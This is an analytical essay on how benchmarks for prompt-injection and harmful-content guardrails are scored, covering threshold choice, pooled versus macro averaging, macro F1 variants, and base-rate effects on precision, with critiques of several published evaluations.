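Goehausen and Sousa tested Gate, their own company's detector, at a single threshold on all 16 datasets to avoid tuning one for each. They chose the threshold with the best pooled F1 among those with a pooled FPR of at most 1%. They set the limit at 1% because operators report that users start to ignore or bypass a detector when its FPR exceeds roughly that rate. The limit reduced Gate's pooled recall from 98.9% to 95.4% and its FPR from 4.2% to 1.0%.

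A pooled false-positive budget can hide large differences between datasets. The published rates imply that the benchmark has about 3,200 harmless prompts, so an FPR of 1% means about 32 false alarms. Gate's results correspond to about 9 false alarms on NotInject and 14 on the harmless WildGuard prompts. These two datasets supply about 40% of the harmless prompts but roughly 70% of the false alarms.

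To check for such differences, Goehausen and Sousa also find the threshold that gives each dataset the target FPR on its own, and measure how much these thresholds vary. If they vary widely, the shared threshold is too strict for some datasets and too lenient for others. The check can't include attack-only datasets because they have no FPR.

Comparisons with other products raise a further problem, because most published results come from different operating points. When a competitor's result includes an FPR for a dataset, Goehausen and Sousa adjust Gate's threshold until its FPR on that dataset is the same, and then compare the main metric, usually F1. This is a fair way to ask which detector separates that dataset's attacks from its harmless prompts better at that FPR. But it produces a different version of Gate for each comparison. On ILION-Bench, a set of role-playing prompts, Gate has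 three F1 scores:

| Threshold used for Gate | Gate's F1 | Competitor's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all 16 datasets | 74.6% | |
| Matched to ILION's FPR of 7.9% | 83.6% | 85.2% |
| Matched to Lakera Guard's FPR of 29.5% | 83.9% | 80.9% |

Someone who runs Gate at the shared threshold should expect the first score on this kind of text. To get the matched scores, they would have to accept far more false alarms.

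The two systems' FPRs can't be matched on NotInject and the harmless WildGuard prompts, because FPR is the result being compared. Goehausen and Sousa therefore use Gate's shared threshold on these datasets. On NotInject, Gate flags 2.7% of the prompts and Lakera Guard flags 12.4%. Gate may be better at recognizing harmless text, or its threshold may be stricter. Only recall on attacks at the same two thresholds could distinguish these explanations.

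On three other datasets, Lakera Guard has a published F1 but, according to Goehausen and Sousa, no published FPR. They set Gate's FPR to 1% for these comparisons and mark them as approximations. The comparisons unfairly favor Gate if Lakera Guard's real FPR was well below 1%, and may understate Gate's lead if it was above 1%.

Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that choosing a threshold on the same prompts they then score is "double-dipping" and slightly overstates Gate's F1. The overstatement could be larger on a small dataset. On their 125 BIPIA prompts, setting the threshold to match a competitor's FPR of 0.0% raises Gate's F1 from 80.2% to 91.9%. If only about six of those prompts are harmless, as the proportions in Fomin's version suggest, the new threshold only has to be above the highest of six scores, and a seventh harmless email could easily exceed it.

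Their rule for choosing comparisons also biases the matched results toward Gate. For every competitor except Lakera Guard, they show a matched result only if the new threshold improves Gate's score, and they leave the comparison out if every available match would lower it.

This criticism applies much less to the shared threshold, although the paper is inconsistent about where that threshold came from. According to one passage, it came from validation data that excluded the scored prompts, but according to others, it came from predictions on those prompts. In the second case, the researchers set the pooled FPR of 1.0% themselves, so it is not an independent finding. Even so, choosing one threshold for 12,111 prompts is unlikely to cause much overfitting.

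### A judge with no threshold to adjust

An LLM judge that gives only a verdict has no threshold, and changing its instructions can move its operating point in unpredictable ways. These are the full results for the four sets of instructions that Fomin tried with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Instructions | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request to classify the prompt | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mention of indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
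| Three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

A paper could truthfully report that this model catches either 11% or 93% of indirect injections. The second set of instructions is better than the first on both measures. Ranking the analyst role against the worked examples requires deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. The analyst role's FPR averages 18.9% but reaches 40.6% on OpenOrca's ordinary questions and instructions.

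The practical solution is to adjust the other guardrail. At an FPR of about 3.5%, Fomin's probe caught 68.2% of the injections, against 46.0% for the judge with worked examples. A tester could also reach FPRs between those of two judges by choosing between them at random for each prompt. Using the worked examples for half of the prompts and the analyst role for the other half would give an expected recall of 69.5% at an FPR of 11.2%. Few companies would want to deploy such a system, but it is a baseline for guardrails with FPRs in that range.

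### Thresholds that stop working after an update

Even a carefully chosen threshold can fail when the model behind it changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on LLMs' internal activations and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the LLM with an updated version and left the probe and threshold unchanged. The largest increase in FPR came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions:

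| Mistral-7B probe | FPR | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 39.6% | 0.917 |
| After the update, old threshold | 15.1% | 79.1% | 0.911 |
| After the update, new threshold | about 1% | 35.1% | 0.911 |

The update raised the probe's scores on harmless prompts as well as on attacks. On a recall-only slice, this would look like a doubling of the probe's ability to catch attacks. Once Shire and Kim restored the FPR to about 1%, recall was slightly lower than before the update. AUROC barely changed because most attacks still scored above most harmless prompts.

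In the first group of tests, which mostly replaced base models with instruction-following ones, the FPR at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second group, which mostly updated models that already followed instructions, it at least doubled in two of nine cases. It fell by more than half in one, the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, where recall also fell from 73.8% to 36.5% but AUROC fell by only 0.004. The researchers also formatted prompts differently in the two groups, so it's unclear from these results which kind of update is riskier. All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters.

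Shire and Kim reset the threshold without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model. This returned the average FPR to within 2% of its target in all nine cases of the first group. The method works only if the stored prompts resemble those used to set the original threshold. It also restores only the FPR, so recall has to be measured again on attacks.

### What if users set their own threshold?

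Customers tune the product's threshold to their own needs, so a vendor might object that a common threshold is artificial. A public chatbot may need an FPR of 0.1%, while a company that reviews every flagged payment request by hand may accept 5%. This is a good reason to report recall at several FPRs, as Jacob and colleagues do, so that each customer can look up the relevant one. At each FPR, the threshold should still be the same for every attack dataset, because customers tune for their traffic and don't know in advance which attack will arrive.

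Separate thresholds make sense when an application can tell its inputs apart without the guardrail's help. An email assistant, for example, can distinguish incoming messages from text the user typed. In the invented example, suppose jailbreaks and everyday questions arrive by chat, and injections and office emails arrive by email. A threshold of 0.4 for chat and 0.7 for email would flag no harmless prompts and catch all the jailbreaks and 20% of the injections. A single threshold of 0.7 would catch only 80% of the jailbreaks. A customer could deploy this improvement, but each threshold has to apply to both the attacks and the harmless text from its channel.

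Tuning also makes it easy to mistakenly combine numbers from different versions of a product. Goehausen and Sousa report that Lakera advertises an FPR as low as 0.1% to 0.2%, which it measured on its own benchmark after calibrating for individual customers. That FPR can't be paired with the recall that outside researchers measured on public datasets at another threshold.

Most customers can estimate an FPR from their own harmless traffic, but few have enough labeled attacks to estimate recall. They can raise the threshold until false alarms are tolerable without seeing how many more attacks they miss as a result. To estimate that, they depend on recall published at a similar FPR, with the FPR measured on harmless text similar to their own.

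## How does macro or pooled averaging change the headline?

The two usual ways to combine a benchmark's slices into one number can rank guardrails differently. A pooled (or micro) average calculates the metric once over all the examples, while a macro average calculates it on each slice and takes the unweighted mean. The terms come from text classification, where the survey *Text Classification Algorithms* (2019) explains that pooling gives every document equal weight and macro averaging gives every category equal weight. In guardrail tests, slices usually take the place of categories.

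In the formulas below, TPᵢ is the number of true positives in slice i and TP is the total over all slices. The other counts follow the same pattern.

| Metric | Pooled | Macro |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Mean of TPᵢ / (TPᵢ + FNᵢ) over slices with attacks |
| FPR | FP / (FP + TN) | Mean of FPᵢ / (FPᵢ + TNᵢ) over slices with harmless prompts |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Mean of 2TPᵢ / (2TPᵢ + FPᵢ + FNᵢ) over the slices the tester includes |

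Goehausen and Sousa misprint the pooled F1 formula, writing FN twice and leaving out FP. The misprinted formula simplifies to recall, which was 95.4% for their detector, Gate. They report an F1 of 97.4%, so they evidently calculated it correctly.

### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose a tester runs two guardrails on two slices that contain only attacks, one with 10,000 prompts and the other with 100:

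| Guardrail | Recall on 10,000 attacks | Recall on 100 attacks | Pooled recall | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 40% | 94.5% | 67.5% |
| Y | 85% | 90% | 85.0% | 87.5% |

X wins by 9.5 points on pooled recall but loses by 20 points on macro recall. Both averages are weighted means of the same two slice recalls, but pooling gives the large slice 99% of the weight and macro averaging gives it 50%. X has the higher average whenever the large slice gets more than five sixths of the weight. X is therefore the better guardrail for a deployment where more than five in six attacks resemble the large slice. The slice sizes are not a reliable estimate of that share, because they often reflect how easy each kind of attack was to collect.

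Macro recall is also less precise here. Because the small slice has only 100 attacks, sampling error alone gives X's macro recall a margin of about ±5 points, compared with about ±0.4 points for its pooled recall. The 20-point gap is too large for this to matter, but many published gaps are only a point or two.

A macro average also depends on how the tester divides the data. If the tester split the large slice into ten languages and each guardrail had the same recall in all ten, X's macro recall would rise to 90.0% and Y's would fall to 85.5%. X would then have the higher recall on both averages, although the prompts and verdicts had not changed.

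### Published results with both averages

Goehausen and Sousa report both averages at two settings, one that limits Gate's pooled FPR to 1% and another with a threshold of 0.5:

| Setting | Average | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% FPR limit | Pooled | 95.4% | 1.0% | 97.4% |
| 1% FPR limit | Macro | 92.7% | 0.9% | 95.7% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | Pooled | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.7% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | Macro | 98.3% | 4.4% | 98.4% |

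At the 1% setting, Gate misses 4.6% of attacks by the pooled average and 7.3% by the macro average. This 2.7-point gap in recall is only 0.6 points at a threshold of 0.5, so the 1% setting must have reduced recall more on some of the smaller datasets. Gate's two lowest F1 scores at the 1% setting are 74.6% on ILION-Bench and 80.2% on BIPIA. These datasets contain only 525 of the benchmark's 12,111 prompts, or about 4%, but are two of the 14 datasets that contain attacks.

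Fomin gives two false positive rates for the same probe on harmless prompts, 6.8% in one table and 6.5% in another. He doesn't mention averaging in either caption, but his results for the five harmless datasets explain the difference. The probe flagged about 2,783 of the 40,922 prompts, which is a pooled rate of 6.8%. The macro average, which is the unweighted mean of the five datasets' rates, is 6.46%. Enron, the dataset with the highest rate, has 24% of the prompts but 20% of the weight in the macro average.

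Recall on harmful requests also differs between the same two tables, at 69.7% in one and 67.0% in the other. The published AdvBench and HarmBench results give 69.9% when pooled and 66.8% when macro-averaged. Neither figure matches exactly, but the averaging method is probably the main reason for this difference too.

A large dataset can strongly affect a comparison between two probes even when the pooled and macro averages for one probe are close. Fomin's probe has an accuracy of 81.8% when he weights datasets by size and 80.6% when he weights them equally, and he concludes that the large datasets don't dominate. But his comparison between two kinds of probe depends heavily on one large dataset, BIPIA. In the pooled average, the probe on raw activations beats the one on sparse features by 7.3 points. BIPIA has 14% of the prompts but accounts for 5.3 of those points, because the raw-activation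 probe is 63.1% accurate on it and the sparse-feature probe is 26.1% accurate. In the macro average, the lead shrinks to 4.2 points.

Equal weights can be a deliberate choice. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison produced in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses three mixed datasets:

| Dataset | Prompts | Share of prompts | Weight in the headline |
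|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | 70% | 33% |
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | 23% | 33% |
| XSTest | 450 | 6% | 33% |

Artificial Analysis uses the mean of the three F1 scores as the headline so that ToxicChat does not dominate it. ToxicChat consists of real chatbot prompts, about 7% of them toxic, which leaves roughly 4,700 harmless prompts. These make up at least 70% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, so most of the opportunities for false alarms in a pooled F1 would come from ToxicChat.

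With equal weighting, each XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as a ToxicChat prompt, and a third of the headline depends on prompts that researchers wrote to be confusing. This weighting is reasonable for comparing how well guardrails handle several kinds of difficulty, but it makes the headline a worse estimate of performance in ordinary chat. Artificial Analysis also publishes recall and the share of safe content allowed, which show the type of error behind a low F1.

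### Averaging recall with F1

All three of those datasets contain both classes. When a benchmark includes single-class slices, the tester must decide how to handle them when averaging F1 scores. One option is to skip them, which discards evidence about missed attacks. Another is to include recall, or the F1 that follows from it, for the attack-only slices, but then the average includes slices where false alarms cannot lower the score.

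In an invented example of the bias, a rule flags every prompt. On a slice that is half attacks, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5, so its F1 is 0.667. Its average over 12 such slices is also 0.667. Adding seven attack-only slices, where it scores 1, raises the ordinary mean to 0.79 and the geometric mean to about 0.77, even though the rule still can't tell attacks from benign prompts.

The same effect can influence how developers design a real guardrail. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe a small model that predicts whether a prompt is safe, which category of harm it belongs to and which jailbreak technique it uses. They tested four rules for combining these predictions. The additional predictions can change a verdict from safe to unsafe, but never the reverse. The average F1 over five benchmarks comes from the paper, and the other two columns are calculated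 here from its results:

| Predictions used | Average F1, five benchmarks | Three mixed benchmarks | Two attack-only benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 87.0 | 82.0 | 94.6 |
| Safety and harm category | 87.7 | 80.6 | 98.4 |
| Safety and jailbreak technique | 87.2 | 80.7 | 97.1 |
| All three | 87.3 | 79.6 | 99.0 |

Zaratiana and colleagues chose the second rule because it has the highest average. On the mixed benchmarks, the simplest rule is best, 1.5 points ahead of the chosen one. The chosen rule's higher average comes from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain only harmful prompts, so extra flags can only help there. When they tried the harm-category rule on four benchmarks of LLM responses, all with both classes, the average stayed at 82.7. A team that considers missed attacks much worse than false alarms might still prefer the chosen rule, but the 0.7-point gain in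 average F1 is weak evidence for it.

Skipping the attack-only benchmarks would cause a different problem by hiding some guardrails' weaknesses. NemoGuard, one of the guardrails in the same paper, ranks fifth of seven by average F1 over all five benchmarks, with 84.6. On the three mixed ones alone, it ranks first with 83.1, just ahead of PolyGuard with 82.8. But its F1 on the attack-only HarmBench is 75.2, which means it caught only about 60% of the attacks.

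Using recall instead of F1 for the attack-only benchmarks lowers NemoGuard's five-benchmark average by 3.3 points, to 81.3, but lowers PolyGuard's by only 0.3 points, to 89.2. PolyGuard's lead grows from 4.8 points to 7.9, even though neither guardrail's verdicts change.

Pooling the counts still leaves F1 biased, because an attack-only slice adds true positives and false negatives but no false positives. Oblakov and colleagues tested the guardrail HiveTraceGuard-Pro on 156 requests, all attacks, and on 156 responses, of which 85 were harmful and 71 safe. It caught 142 of the attacks and 66 of the harmful responses, but flagged 40 of the safe responses. F1 on the responses alone is 0.69. Adding the requests raises it to 0.85, even though the guardrail still flags more than half of the safe responses. The researchers sensibly decline to use the combined result as a summary.

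A better solution is to average recall over every slice that contains attacks and FPR over every slice that contains harmless prompts, and report both. This uses every slice and keeps the two metrics separate. Oblakov and colleagues do this for the full benchmark, which they divide into 19 groups. HiveTraceGuard-Pro misses 18.4% of attacks on average over the 19 groups, and its average FPR is 25.4% over the 12 groups that contain harmless prompts. The pooled figures are 15.6% and 26.8%, so pooling makes the guardrail look better at catching attacks and worse at avoiding false alarms.

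### A ranking based on 19 group scores

Oblakov and colleagues base their main ranking of 35 guardrails on a single number, but it avoids the worst of the problem with F1. On a mixed dataset, the score is the harmonic mean of recall and 1 − FPR, so a guardrail that flags everything gets 0 because its 1 − FPR is 0. On attack-only datasets, the score is recall, and on harmless-only ones it is 1 − FPR. Each group's score is the harmonic mean of its dataset scores, and the ranking uses the geometric mean of the 19 group scores, called the "aggregate key".

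On XSafety, one of the public datasets, a guardrail that flagged every harmless prompt had an F1 of 96.0%, while the best F1 among the 31 guardrails with a false positive rate below 95% was 67.5%.

Seven of the 19 groups contain only attacks, so more than a third of the ranking still comes from slices where false alarms cost nothing. The paper gives all 19 group scores for seven guardrails, which makes it possible to try other averages. The last three columns below are calculated here, assuming that the seven attack-only groups are the ones whose component datasets are all lists of attacks:

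| Guardrail | Published key | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean, 12 mixed groups | Lowest group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 0.764 | 0.810 | 0.692 | 0.157 |
| SingGuard-2B | 0.755 | 0.777 | 0.723 | 0.394 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.696 | 0.326 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 0.742 | 0.784 | 0.673 | 0.192 |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.723 | 0.401 |
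| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.726 | 0.790 | 0.642 | 0.108 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-0.6B | 0.720 | 0.769 | 0.672 | 0.135 |

Without the attack-only groups, the larger YuFeng model falls from first to fourth of the seven, and OpenGuardrails rises from fifth to a tie for first. With an ordinary mean of all 19 groups, HiveTraceGuard-Pro drops from third to sixth, and Qwen3Guard rises from sixth to second.

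Much of this movement comes from one group, RTP-LX, which contains requests and responses in Russian and English. A geometric mean responds to proportional differences, so very low scores have a large effect. Qwen3Guard scored 0.108 on RTP-LX, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro scored 0.326. If Qwen3Guard had also scored 0.326, its key would have been about 0.769, the highest in the suite. The larger YuFeng model is first again on the mixed groups if RTP-LX is also left out, so its fall to fourth isn't good evidence that it generally flags too much.

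RTP-LX is a weak basis for decisions of this size because the FPR on its English responses is calculated from only 26 harmless examples. The argument for a geometric mean is that slightly better results elsewhere shouldn't make up for a guardrail's serious failure in one area. That principle is reasonable, but it works well only if the lowest scores are reliable.

The geometric mean also heavily penalizes specialized tools. The larger version of PromptGuard 2, which is built to detect attacks on an LLM's instructions rather than harmful content in general, has a geometric mean of 0.0006. This score reflects near-total failure on some groups outside the tool's purpose and barely measures how well the tool does its own job.

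The choice of groups affects the ranking too. Three of the 19 groups are internal sets that the researchers built and used during development. Without these sets, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's key falls from 0.743 to 0.715 and its rank falls from third to fifth. The researchers report this and also warn against treating HiveTraceGuard-Pro's narrow lead over Shieldstral as stable, since they ran each guardrail only once.

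### Two formulas for macro F1

A tester can calculate macro F1 over the same slices in two ways. The first is the mean of the slices' F1 scores, as in the table of formulas above. The second is the F1 of the slices' mean precision and mean recall. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) found both formulas in use under the same name. They proved that the two formulas' results can differ by as much as 0.5 and that the formulas can rank classifiers differently.

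Opitz and Burst wrote about averages over classes, but the mathematics is the same for slices. Suppose two guardrails have these results on two mixed slices:

| Guardrail | Precision and recall, slice 1 | Precision and recall, slice 2 | Mean of F1 scores | F1 of the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| W | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

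V misses half of the attacks in one slice, and half of its flags in the other are false alarms. F1 penalizes an imbalance between precision and recall, so V scores only 0.67 on each slice. If the tester averages precision and recall across the slices before computing F1, the high values offset the low ones and the imbalance disappears. This is why the F1 of the mean precision and recall is never lower than the mean of the F1 scores.

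*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that the F1 of the means can't be broken down into a contribution from each class. It can't be broken down by slice either, because the formula multiplies the precision of one slice by the recall of another. This makes it hard to trace a low score to the slice that caused it.

Single-class slices particularly distort this second formula. Suppose a guardrail has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9 on a mixed slice, for an F1 of 0.64. Precision is automatically 1 on an attack-only slice, so adding one with the same recall raises mean precision to 0.75 and the F1 of the means to 0.82, even though the guardrail has shown no improvement in precision.

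The difference between formulas might explain why Goehausen and Sousa report a macro F1 of 95.7%, which is higher than their listed scores allow. They describe it as the mean of the datasets' F1 scores. Converting recall to F1 for the attack-only datasets, and assuming a perfect score on HackAPrompt, the one dataset without a listed result, gives a mean of at most 94.9%. Leaving out the attack-only datasets lowers it to about 93%. An F1 calculated from their macro recall of 92.7% would be 95.7% if their mean precision were about 98.9%, but they don't publish a macro precision, so this is only a guess.

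A third method is to calculate F1 from the pooled counts. Forman and Scholz warned in 2010 that papers and software were calculating F1 across cross-validation folds in incompatible ways, and *How can the F1-score help with dealing with class imbalance?* by Raschka cites their paper when it presents the three methods. Pooling the counts is natural in ordinary cross-validation because the folds are random samples of the same data, so there is little reason to care about each one separately. Guardrail slices, however, come from different sources, and readers often most need to know how the slices differ.

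"Macro F1" can also mean an average over the safe and unsafe classes. Zaratiana and colleagues call all their benchmark results macro-averaged F1, but their scores on attack-only sets can't be averages over both classes. With even one missed attack, such an average could be at most 0.5, and most of the published scores on those sets are above 0.9.

### Duplicates, translations and missing slices

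A macro average counts every slice as separate evidence, which is wrong when two slices contain nearly the same prompts. For example, if the Russian and English versions of Oblakov and colleagues' prompt injections were separate slices, the same attacks would count twice, and a guardrail that handled them well would get credit twice.

Pooling would also count these attacks twice, but macro averaging has the additional problem of giving even a small copy as much weight as a large dataset. Fomin avoided this by merging Gandalf, which has only 114 prompts, into Mosscap. As a separate dataset, Gandalf would have counted as much in his macro averages as the roughly 10,000 Mosscap prompts.

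Oblakov and colleagues reduce the problem by grouping related datasets before averaging, which turns 44 datasets into 19 groups. For example, the two sets of injections form one group, and five language versions of StrongREJECT++ form another. Some overlap remains, because one internal group contains ordinary Russian prompts and another contains versions of 795 of those prompts disguised in eight ways, such as by swapping letters. Testing disguised prompts separately is useful, but results on the two groups are probably related.

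Goehausen and Sousa count three parts of GenTel as separate datasets because each covers a different kind of attack. Gate's F1 scores on the three are 99.0%, 97.6% and 99.7%. Its mean F1 over the 13 datasets with attacks and a listed score is about 94.5%, and would fall to about 93.8% if GenTel were counted as one dataset. Either choice is defensible, but the difference is as large as many that papers present as improvements.

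Missing results raise a related problem, because two averages are comparable only if they cover the same slices. In one chart, Goehausen and Sousa average each competitor's F1 and FPR over whichever benchmarks have suitable published results, which for some competitors is a single benchmark. A guardrail can therefore appear better than another just because outside researchers tested it on easier data. The chart marks the single-benchmark competitors in a different color, but it is safer to compare two guardrails only on benchmarks that have results for both.

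### Choosing an average

Pooled recall is the share of all the attacks in a collection that the guardrail caught. It is the right choice when the collection resembles the attacks a service receives, such as when the prompts are a random sample of logged attacks. It also makes sense when the slices are arbitrary divisions of similar data, since pooling then gives the most precise estimate. The sizes of public datasets rarely reflect the mix of attacks a service receives. Fomin limited most of his datasets to about 10,000 prompts to keep the computation manageable, so the weights in his pooled figures partly reflect that limit.

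Macro recall measures how well the guardrail does on a typical slice from the list. It suits a developer who wants broad coverage and has no reason to consider one kind of attack more important than another, but the list must have one slice for each distinct kind of attack. Someone who knows the likely mix of attacks can do better than the macro or pooled average by weighting the slices to match that mix.

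Neither average describes an attacker who finds the guardrail's weak point and keeps using it. For that, the most relevant figure is the recall on the worst slice. These are the results for Fomin's probe on the single-class datasets, with the recall averages calculated here:

| | Pooled | Macro | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, six attack-only datasets | 75.4% | 73.2% | 42.8% (HarmBench) |
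| FPR, five harmless-only datasets | 6.8% | 6.5% | 17.4% (Enron) |

Switching between pooled and macro averaging changes recall by about two points, but recall on the worst dataset is more than 30 points below either average. Similarly, a company that wanted to screen office email would care much more about the worst FPR, 17.4%, than about an average that includes everyday questions.

Worst-slice results are sensitive to chance, especially when a benchmark has many small slices. If a guardrail's true recall is 80% on each of 20 slices with 25 attacks each, the lowest measured recall will be about 64% on average. A tester who adds more slices will tend to find a lower minimum even if the guardrail performs equally well on all of them. Testers can address this by setting a minimum slice size in advance and reporting a confidence interval for the worst result.

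The worst slice may also fall outside the guardrail's purpose or contain mislabeled prompts, so someone should read a sample of the errors before drawing conclusions from it. A report that gives the worst recall should also give the worst FPR at the same threshold.

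## How do base rates change the headline?

When a tester combines an attack list with an archive of harmless prompts, the sizes of the two files determine the base rate, the share of the combined set that is harmful. Goehausen and Sousa report that a rule that flags all 12,111 of their prompts would have an F1 of 84.44%. Such a rule has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). An F1 of 84.44% therefore implies that about 73% of the prompts are attacks. That share results from how the researchers built the set, not from real traffic. They capped how many prompts they took from each source, and eight of the 16 datasets contribute exactly 1,000.

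Other benchmarks have different base rates. About 47% of Fomin's prompts are attacks, and 91% of the prompts in da Cruz Filho and colleagues' four slices are harmful. About 7% of the real chatbot prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, and serious attacks are probably much rarer.

### From recall and FPR to precision

Suppose a guardrail checks N prompts. Of these, πN are harmful and it flags a share R of them, where R is its recall. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags a share of them equal to its FPR. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

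Precision = (π × R) / (π × R + (1 − π) × FPR)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given an attack into the probability of an attack given a flag. With the limit on false alarms, Goehausen and Sousa's detector, Gate, has a recall of 95.4% and an FPR of 1.0%. If those rates stayed the same in traffic with fewer attacks, a million prompts would give these results:

| Base rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
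|---|---|---|---|
| 73% (the test set) | 696,420 | 2,700 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 95,400 | 9,000 | 91.4% |
| 1% | 9,540 | 9,900 | 49.1% |
| 0.1% | 954 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Goehausen and Sousa report the 99.6% precision in the first row. That figure is correct for their test set, but a customer could be badly wrong to read it as the chance that a flagged prompt is an attack. At a base rate of 0.1%, more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

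Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small office whose machines write a million log records a day. With two break-ins a day, each affecting ten records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, which sounds excellent, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

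Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits how useful such a system can be. The same is true of Gate at a base rate of 0.1%. Cutting its recall from 95.4% to 70% would lower precision only from 8.7% to 6.5%, but cutting its FPR from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to 49%. For 90% of flags to be correct, the FPR would have to be about 0.011%, or one false alarm per roughly 9,400 harmless prompts.

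A test set needs many harmless prompts to demonstrate such a low rate. If a guardrail raises no false alarms on n harmless prompts, the 95% upper limit on its FPR is about 3/n. A tester would therefore need about 28,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms, but Goehausen and Sousa have only about 3,300 harmless prompts.

### Which metrics depend on the base rate?

The ten-prompt example used earlier for AUROC had five harmful prompts and five harmless ones. Copying each harmless prompt 99 times lowers the base rate from 50% to 1% without changing what either class contains. At a threshold of 0.5, the metrics become:

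| Metric | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Precision | 75% | 2.9% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Average precision | 0.885 | 0.61 |

Recall and FPR stay the same because each uses only one class. AUROC also stays the same, because every comparison between a harmful prompt and a harmless one now occurs 99 times, which leaves the proportions unchanged. The other four metrics change because they combine results from both classes. Accuracy rises here, but a rule that flags nothing would be 99% accurate at the lower base rate.

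The first three metrics stay constant only if the mix of prompts within each class stays the same, and in practice that mix usually changes along with the base rate. Suppose 0.1% of a service's prompts are old jailbreaks, and its guardrail catches 95% of them. Then a campaign of email injections raises the base rate to 0.5%, and the guardrail catches only 40% of the injections. Recall falls to 51% because most attacks are now injections. With an FPR of 1%, precision is about 20%, whereas the formula with the old recall would have given 32%.

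The harmless class changes too. A new group of customers who write about computer security could raise the FPR even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Gate's 1% FPR is an average over harmless prompts, about 40% of which come from two sets chosen to test for false alarms, so its FPR on a particular company's traffic could be lower or higher.

### A ranking by recall

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, compared 14 guardrails on 79,331 samples. The researchers work for the AI company Domyn. They combined four sources and kept only the material that fitted eight categories of harm, such as violence, threats and self-harm:

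| Source | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 103 | 0 |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 0 |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 35,938 |
| Total | 43,393 (54.7%) | 35,938 (45.3%) |

All the harmless samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text with automated toxicity scores. Alibaba's guardrail model, Qwen Guard, has a precision of 60.5% on this source alone. Adding the three harmful-only sources raises its precision to 68.8%, although its false alarms stay the same.

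Harsh and colleagues rank the guardrails by recall and name Qwen Guard the best. They don't list the FPRs, but a reader can recover them. The published AUROCs match a ROC curve with just one operating point, for which the area is (1 + R − FPR) / 2, so the FPR is 1 + R − 2 × AUROC. The published precisions give nearly the same values. (The paper's chart of confusion matrices agrees for Qwen Guard but implies higher FPRs for the other 13, so it contradicts the paper's own tables.)

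| Guardrail | Recall | FPR (calculated) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Flag everything* | *100%* | *100%* | *0.707* |
| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 46.1% | 0.756 |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.2% | 31.2% | 0.761 |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 33.2% | 0.734 |
| MD-Judge | 70.9% | 31.4% | 0.720 |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 25.1% | 0.726 |
| DynaGuard | 66.6% | 23.8% | 0.715 |
| DuoGuard | 63.6% | 24.1% | 0.693 |
| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 35.8% | 0.635 |
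| PoliteGuard | 58.7% | 53.7% | 0.578 |
| GuardReasoner | 51.1% | 22.5% | 0.604 |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 11.9% | 0.586 |
| Llama Guard | 33.3% | 11.0% | 0.468 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 7.2% | 0.380 |
| MetaHateBERT | 15.8% | 10.1% | 0.254 |

The guardrail with the highest recall flags about 46% of the harmless samples. A rule that flags everything would rank above it because recall doesn't count false alarms. F1 does count them, but at this base rate they lower the score so little that the same rule would still beat eight of the 14 guardrails. By recall minus false positive rate (FPR), Nemotron Safety comes first with 46.0 points and Qwen Guard falls to seventh with 37.9.

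The 46% does not estimate how much ordinary traffic Qwen Guard would block, because most of the "harmless" samples are borderline. Harsh and colleagues call a text from RealToxicityPrompts harmful if its highest toxicity score is above 0.5, and their counts at other cutoffs show that 79% of the "harmless" samples score between 0.3 and 0.5.

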